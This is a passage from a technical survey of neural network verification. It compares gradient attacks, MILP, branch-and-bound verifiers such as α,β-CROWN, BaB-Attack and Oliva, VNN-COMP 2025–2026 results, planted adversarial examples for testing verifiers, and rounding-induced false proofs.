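The tanh is smooth, so it provides a useful gradient for training. A plain count of unstable neurons would not, because a tiny change in the weights leaves the count unchanged. The tanh is steepest where l·u = −1 and almost flat where l·u is strongly negative, so training mostly affects neurons that it can still make stable and has little effect on those with very wide ranges.

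Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues first made the weights sparse, which alone made some intractable verification problems tractable. Adding the stability term then sped up verification by another factor of 4 to 13. Accuracy fell slightly on handwritten digits and more on colour images.

High sparsity can also reduce accuracy. When Tjeng and colleagues set 90% instead of 80% of the first-layer weights in their 500-neuron digit classifier to zero, average verification time fell from 70 seconds to 22 and timeouts fell to 0.8%, but test error rose from 4.22% to 4.93%.

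Later certified training mostly optimizes bounds on the network's output rather than adding a separate penalty for each neuron. SABR, for example, computes bounds on small, carefully chosen parts of the perturbation box, which Das and colleagues say improves both ordinary and certified accuracy. Easier verification is a by-product of this training and is not guaranteed, as the timeouts in the wide networks above show.

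ReluSplitter, a tool by Li and Nguyen, instead makes stable neurons unstable, without changing what the network computes, to create harder test problems for verifiers. A simple way is to replace an always-on neuron's output z with ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c, where c lies inside the neuron's range. This expression always equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. Since the function stays the same, any extra difficulty comes from how the network is written. In the 2026 competition, the two leading verifiers solved all 120 problems in a set that mixes original and altered networks. NeuralSAT solved 90% of them, and a simple verifier without branching solved 43%.

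### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs the verifiers on hardware of equal cost and weights each set of problems equally. In 2025, α,β-CROWN won the main track with 1,567 of 1,600 possible points, ahead of NeuralSAT (1,430), PyRAT (1,228) and CORA (987). Kaulen and colleagues report that it solved 2,575 problems, 1,082 of them (42%) by finding counterexamples.

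In 2026, α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344 of 2,400 points. Vibecheck, a new verifier that its two developers wrote with an AI coding tool over two months, came second with 2,279. PyRAT had 1,814 and NeuralSAT 1,726. NeuralSAT lost many points to penalties because 94 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Counterexamples made up 1,182 of these, or 37%, but that share is misleading. More than half of the counterexamples, 662, came from safeNLP, a set of problems about sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without that set, the share falls to 25%. The competition therefore tells us more about proofs than about the search for adversarial examples, especially on large networks.

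The next table shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on five sets of image problems. VGG-16 is an ImageNet classifier, and a vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved safe | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
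| Residual, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |

For the residual networks and the transformers, the problem designers removed images that a basic version of CROWN could already prove safe. The verifier would therefore solve a larger share of ordinary test images than of these. For the transformers, they also removed most images on which PGD finds an adversarial example, which explains why there are no counterexamples.

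The smallest networks in the table have the lowest share of solved problems. Transformers multiply the outputs of neurons together, so fixing which ReLUs are on no longer leaves a linear program. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result may not be reliable. The set has so few known counterexamples that a false proof would be hard to detect, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other sets. It also solved only 24.5% of the problems with 100 classes.

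SuperSimple runs PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives an idea of what branch and bound adds. In the main track, SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007), but only 27% as many proofs. On the residual networks with 100 classes, both found 33 counterexamples. At this size, branch and bound is mainly useful for proofs.

A ranking doesn't show which problems each verifier solves. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* examined the 2022 competition and found that nnenum and PeregriNN, which did about equally well on fully connected networks, each solved many problems that the other did not. Running several verifiers on the same problem can therefore settle more cases than running only the top-ranked one.

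### What remains out of reach

The network size at which exact search stops working depends on training, box size, and the number of inputs. The number of inputs matters because a verifier can split the box directly when it has few dimensions. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 problems on image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

With hundreds of inputs, the limit can be very low. LayerABS, for example, timed out on a quarter of the images for a digit classifier with 1,800 neurons. Certified training raises the limit to tens of thousands of neurons, and sometimes beyond 100,000, but does not remove it. One set of problems in the 2026 competition used the six certified classifiers described above and deliberately included images whose verification had timed out before. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems, and no other verifier solved more than 33.

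The VGG-16 result covers 18 problems on one network, and some of them allow a change to only a single pixel, so it does not show that exact search works on ImageNet classifiers in general. Even on transformers with only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN fails to solve more than a third of the selected problems.

These methods are much further from handling large language models. In the safeNLP problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that reads 30 of them. The perturbation box surrounds those 30 numbers, so a proof covers the classifier but not how the language model would respond to a changed sentence outside that box.

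## Comparison with gradient attacks and with plain MILP

PGD is fast but can miss adversarial examples, and we can calculate exactly how often it does so in the example network. Suppose PGD starts at a random point in the box and lowers the margin in very small steps.

PGD reaches (1, 1) from 47% of the box. In another 34%, the gradient is zero, so PGD never moves. From the remaining 19%, PGD lowers x1 and raises x2 until it gets stuck in the triangle where the margin is 1.5 everywhere. A single run therefore fails about 53% of the time. Ten independent runs all fail with probability 0.53^10, or about 0.2%.

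Only 2.3% of the points in the box are adversarial, so an attempt that follows the gradient is 20 times as likely to succeed as one that picks a random point. The exact method finds (1, 1) every time by solving one linear program, but on this network ten runs of PGD are almost as reliable.

Restarts help much less when few starting points lead to an adversarial example. If a fraction p of the starting points in the box lead to one, n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/10,000, a thousand runs all fail about 90% of the time. Nobody knows p in advance, so failed runs do not prove that the network is safe.

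### What PGD missed in 2017

Tjeng and colleagues measured how many adversarial examples PGD missed. The table covers four networks that classify digits, each with 4,804 ReLUs and tested on the box size it was trained for. The PGD and exact columns give the share of test images that the network misclassifies somewhere in the box, including images it gets wrong without any change. The last column leaves those images out.

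| Largest change | Wrong without any change | PGD | Exact | Share of vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD, started once per image, nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image. Its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached the limit set by the box, and most of the misses were near that limit. Tjeng and colleagues expected this, because a box that barely reaches the nearest adversarial example probably contains few others, and few starting points lead to them. They pointed out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many adversarial examples just inside the limit, so that it looks robust when tested with PGD but isn't.

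The exact search beat PGD partly because it used Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver. With the free solver Cbc, the search showed an error of at least 4.30% on the first classifier in the table, still above PGD's 4.11%. With GLPK, another free solver, it timed out on almost 4% of images and showed an error of at least 3.50%, so it found fewer adversarial examples than PGD.

Gradient attacks have improved since then. Zhang and colleagues ran three stronger ones on two of the colour-image classifiers from the 2017 paper. Two were versions of PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and one of these used starting points selected to make the network's outputs as varied as possible. The third was AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that need no tuning. The table shows the number of correctly classified test images for which each method found an adversarial example.

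| Classifier | PGD, 2017 | MILP, 2017 | Three attacks, 2022 | Still undecided in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 909 | 1,070 | 1,071 | 0 |
| Residual | 359 | 436 | 463 | 1 |

The newer attacks found more adversarial examples than the MILP search had found with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The verifier α,β-CROWN then proved nearly all the remaining images safe. Both classifiers had certified training. Zhang and colleagues found many more undecided images, neither successfully attacked nor proved safe, on networks without it.

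### Searching on/off patterns instead of inputs

Since each on/off pattern leaves only a linear problem, a search can move from pattern to pattern instead of following the gradient. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) searches this way for the nearest adversarial example. The attack picks random points around the best adversarial examples found so far and, for each point, solves a small convex problem to find the nearest adversarial example with the same pattern.

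The program always found the nearest adversarial example in tests on 50 images of digits and two networks with 50 and 65 hidden neurons, as a MILP solver confirmed. It checked at most 1,531 patterns per image. The leading gradient attack for this task at the time found adversarial examples that were farther away than the nearest one, by an average of 3% for one network and 7% for the other, and by up to 45% in the worst case.

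BaB-Attack, Zhang and colleagues' method, is designed for images on which gradient attacks have failed and a verifier has not proved robustness. It first computes bounds on every neuron with α-CROWN, runs PGD from varied starting points, and keeps a pool of near misses, the inputs with the smallest positive margins. It then runs two searches in parallel.

One search works down from the full problem on a GPU. It takes eight neurons, forms all 256 combinations of on and off, and computes a lower bound on the margin for each. It discards every combination whose bound is positive, picks some of the others at random, and splits each of these on eight more neurons. The random choice favors more negative bounds, so a combination with a bound of −20 is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one with −10. This beam search quickly fixes many neurons. Verifiers usually split the branch with the worst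 bound first, which gives a wide, shallow tree. That is fine for a proof, which has to cover every branch anyway, but a search for an adversarial example only needs to go deep in a branch that contains one.

Before all the neurons are fixed, BaB-Attack passes the most promising combinations to a MILP solver. It also fixes every neuron that has the same state in all the near misses. This step restricts the search, so it can exclude real adversarial examples.

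The other search runs on the processor and starts from a near miss. It keeps each neuron on or off as in that near miss, except for the neurons on which the near misses disagree, which are left free. A MILP solver then looks for the lowest margin. If the result is not adversarial, it joins the pool of near misses and can serve as a new starting point.

In the reduced example network, suppose the pool contains (0.6, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.7), both with a margin of 0.1. The neurons a1 and b2 are on at both points, while a2 is off at the first and on at the second. BaB-Attack therefore fixes a1 and b2 as on and leaves a2 free, and the solver finds (1, 1). The condition g < 0 already implies that a1 and b2 must be on. BaB-Attack infers this only from the near misses, and the inference can be wrong. If all the points in the pool came from the triangle where PGD gets stuck, BaB-Attack would fix a1 as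 off and exclude every adversarial example.

### BaB-Attack compared with MILP

Zhang and colleagues compared BaB-Attack with a MILP solver on hard images, which the three attacks could not turn into adversarial examples and α,β-CROWN could not prove safe. Each program had eight processor cores and up to an hour per image. Pixels could change by up to 0.3 for digits and 2/255 for colour images. The table gives the number of adversarial examples found and the average time, excluding searches that timed out.

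| Network | Hard images | MILP | BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, A | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| Digits, B | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| Colour images, C | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| Colour images, D | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| Colour images, E | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| Colour images, F | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

BaB-Attack was faster than the MILP solver on every network and found more adversarial examples on three of them. Only BaB-Attack used a GPU, so the speed-up is not due to the method alone. Both used the same tight α-CROWN bounds, so the MILP solver was not at a disadvantage in preprocessing.

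BaB-Attack found 88 adversarial examples on the 3,200 hard images, compared with 56 for MILP. The three attacks had already found 13,430 on the same six networks, so BaB-Attack increased the total by only 0.7%. The rest of the hard images may be safe, or they may have adversarial examples that neither method found.

Other attacks did much worse on the hard images. The best of them, Square, changes random square patches of the image without using gradients. It found seven adversarial examples in total. However, it ran for only 8 to 12 seconds per image, so we don't know what it would have found in the time that BaB-Attack took. Also, AutoAttack, which includes a version of Square, had already failed on the hard images.

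Zhang and colleagues also tested parts of BaB-Attack separately. The table shows how many adversarial examples each version found on the two digit classifiers.

| Version | Digits, A | Digits, B |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with random choices | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided, fixing neurons on which near misses agree | 16 | 10 |
| Guided, with the search around near misses | 20 | 31 |
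| All parts together | 20 | 32 |

The search around near misses made the largest difference on network B. This search depends on PGD for its first near misses, so the failed attempts of a gradient attack can give an exact solver useful starting points.

### Visiting likely counterexamples first

Verifiers can also find counterexamples sooner by changing the order in which they visit branches. ABONN, which Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, gives each undecided branch the score

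λ·(depth/K) + (1 − λ)·(p/p_min),

where depth is the number of neurons fixed so far, K is the total number of neurons, p is the branch's lower bound on the margin and p_min is the lowest such bound. Both terms are meant to indicate how likely the branch is to contain a counterexample. The bound is more accurate when more neurons are fixed, so a bound that is still negative deep in the tree is more suspicious.

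The weight λ was 0.5 in the main tests. At that weight, fixing ten more neurons in a network of 6,244 adds only 0.0008 to the score, so the order depends almost entirely on the bound. Because the scores can be misleading, ABONN also adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited. This approach is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, best known from game-playing programs.

ABONN solved 248 of 336 problems on three colour-image classifiers, compared with 110 for α,β-CROWN and 76 for a verifier that explores the tree level by level. On two digit classifiers, ABONN solved 149 of 216 problems and the level-by-level verifier solved 154.

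Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, use a similar score in a verifier called Oliva. One version always follows the branch with the highest score, while the other sometimes picks a branch at random, less often as the search goes on. They report speed-ups of up to 80 times over a level-by-level verifier, but the median was about 2.2 times. The gain came mainly from problems with counterexamples. On safe problems, Oliva took about as long as the level-by-level verifier.

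The first version of Oliva solved 539 of 690 problems, and α,β-CROWN solved 307. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite ranking in a later test on the same five networks, with 500 problems and the same limit of 1,000 seconds.

| Verifier | Proved safe | Counterexamples | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 371 |
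| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 328 |
| BMiner | 373 | 12 | 385 |

Oliva still found the most counterexamples, but most of the solved problems in this set were safe. BMiner, the verifier Ren and colleagues introduce, mainly speeds up proofs. The lower bound on the margin usually rises as more neurons are fixed, so BMiner fixes several at once and skips the bounds in between. The faster of its two versions, shown in the table, cut the average time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN.

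These experiments ran on eight-core processors, although α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs. Fukuda et al. and Zhang, Bandara et al. also compared their programs only with other verifiers. A gradient attack might have found many of the same counterexamples in seconds.

### Adversarial examples hidden on purpose

On ordinary networks, nobody knows how many adversarial examples every method misses. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 26 small networks to have ten adversarial examples each at known positions close to the edge of the box, and to classify other inputs in the box correctly.

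These two goals conflict. If the wrong class wins by a large margin at the planted point, the gradient leads attacks towards it, so the training aims for a margin of only 0.01. Training against a new PGD attack can also undo the protection against earlier ones. The program therefore keeps up to 300 recent attacks for each input and trains on all of them.

Of the 260 planted examples, 206 were missed by both AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. They lie in very small regions. On one network, where each input value could change by up to 0.5, the nearest correctly classified input was about 0.00026 away on average.

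Verifiers rarely found the planted examples either. With a limit of 100 seconds, none found more than 4% on average in the ReLU networks with one to three convolutional layers and no pooling. The best result on fully connected networks was 25%. Exact methods would eventually find all of them, but 100 seconds was too short to search even these small networks.

Some verifiers certified unsafe inputs as safe. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both did so for ten inputs when they split on neurons. Both used a library that computed wrong bounds for a type of pooling layer, and its developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs on networks with activation functions other than ReLU or with attention layers. Zhou, Shen and colleagues found no false proofs on the fully connected networks or on the ReLU networks without pooling or attention.

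The verification competition now includes problems of this kind. Every problem in the 2025 set had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues note. The 2026 set added a residual network, according to Ladner and colleagues.

These networks are useful for testing verifiers, but they don't tell us how common such well-hidden examples are in networks trained for ordinary use.

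### Rounding errors

Rounding can also make a bug-free verifier give a false proof. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for adversarial examples within distances that certification methods had declared safe. Their attack moves from the original input towards the nearest point where the classification changes, and stops at the edge of the certified region. It then tries many inputs that differ from the point where it stopped only in the last few digits.

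The attack succeeded on more than 50% of inputs for random linear classifiers and up to 15% for a neural network that classifies digits. Some of these successes relied on rounding in the measured size of the change. When Jin and colleagues ruled this out, the success rates fell but stayed above zero.

Shrinking the certified distance by a small fixed amount is not a reliable solution, because the error depends on the network and the data. In some cases, the attack still worked after the distance was reduced by 0.1. The recommended alternative is interval arithmetic that always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the true value stays between them.

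Rounding can also create false adversarial examples, because MILP solvers accept small violations of the constraints. If a solver treats a binary variable of 0.00001 as zero and the neuron's upper bound is 1,000, the constraint y ≤ u·a allows an output of 0.01 from a neuron that should be off. With an upper bound of 10, the error is at most 0.0001, so tighter bounds also make the solver's answers more accurate.

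The final check of a candidate on the original network should therefore use the number format the network will run in. If the input is an ordinary image file, its pixels must also be rounded to multiples of 1/255 first. With a limit of 2/255, each pixel has at most five possible values, and an adversarial example that falls between them may no longer be adversarial after rounding.

### What a fair comparison needs

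A comparison should give each program comparable hardware and the same total time, including preprocessing and every restart. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues compared repeated runs of Oliva's randomized version with ABONN, which is deterministic. Oliva found counterexamples that ABONN missed, but some of this advantage came from the extra attempts. A fairer test would give ABONN as much time as all of Oliva's runs combined.

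Average times are comparable only if they cover the same problems. On digit classifier B, BaB-Attack averaged 167 seconds and MILP averaged 2,210 seconds, but these averages cover different images because the two programs did not finish the same ones. A better measure is the number of problems each program has solved after 10 seconds, a minute, an hour and so on. Proofs and counterexamples also need separate counts, because the combined totals on ACAS Xu were misleading.

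The choice of problems matters just as much, as the two tests of Oliva show. A fast attack such as PGD should run first, and the results should include the number of adversarial examples it found. Otherwise, a slow method gets credit for problems that PGD could have solved in seconds. But a comparison on only the remaining problems doesn't measure how good PGD is in general, because those are the problems it failed to solve.

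A comparison with "plain MILP" should also specify the encoding, since a poorly encoded baseline can make a new method look fast. Symmetric bounds alone made Tjeng and colleagues' verifier more than a thousand times slower.

### Which method to use

For most networks, a gradient attack with many restarts is the best way to start. It takes seconds and finds most of the adversarial examples that any method is known to find. If the gradient is often zero, as in networks with binary weights and step functions, a method that doesn't need gradients, such as Square or IProp, may work better. For networks with only a few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, trying random points is a good first test.

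If the attack fails on a network with certified training, a verifier with fast bounds can often prove the remaining images safe, so a longer search for adversarial examples would be wasted. Without such training, many images may stay undecided. BaB-Attack is worth trying on these if the network is a ReLU network small enough for a verifier and there is time to spend a few minutes on each image.

A full MILP with tight bounds is most useful on small networks, or on larger ones with few unstable neurons. It can find the nearest adversarial example and prove that no closer one exists. If only a proof is needed, a branch-and-bound verifier that computes its bounds on a GPU is usually faster. For large networks trained in the ordinary way, no known method can reliably determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance.
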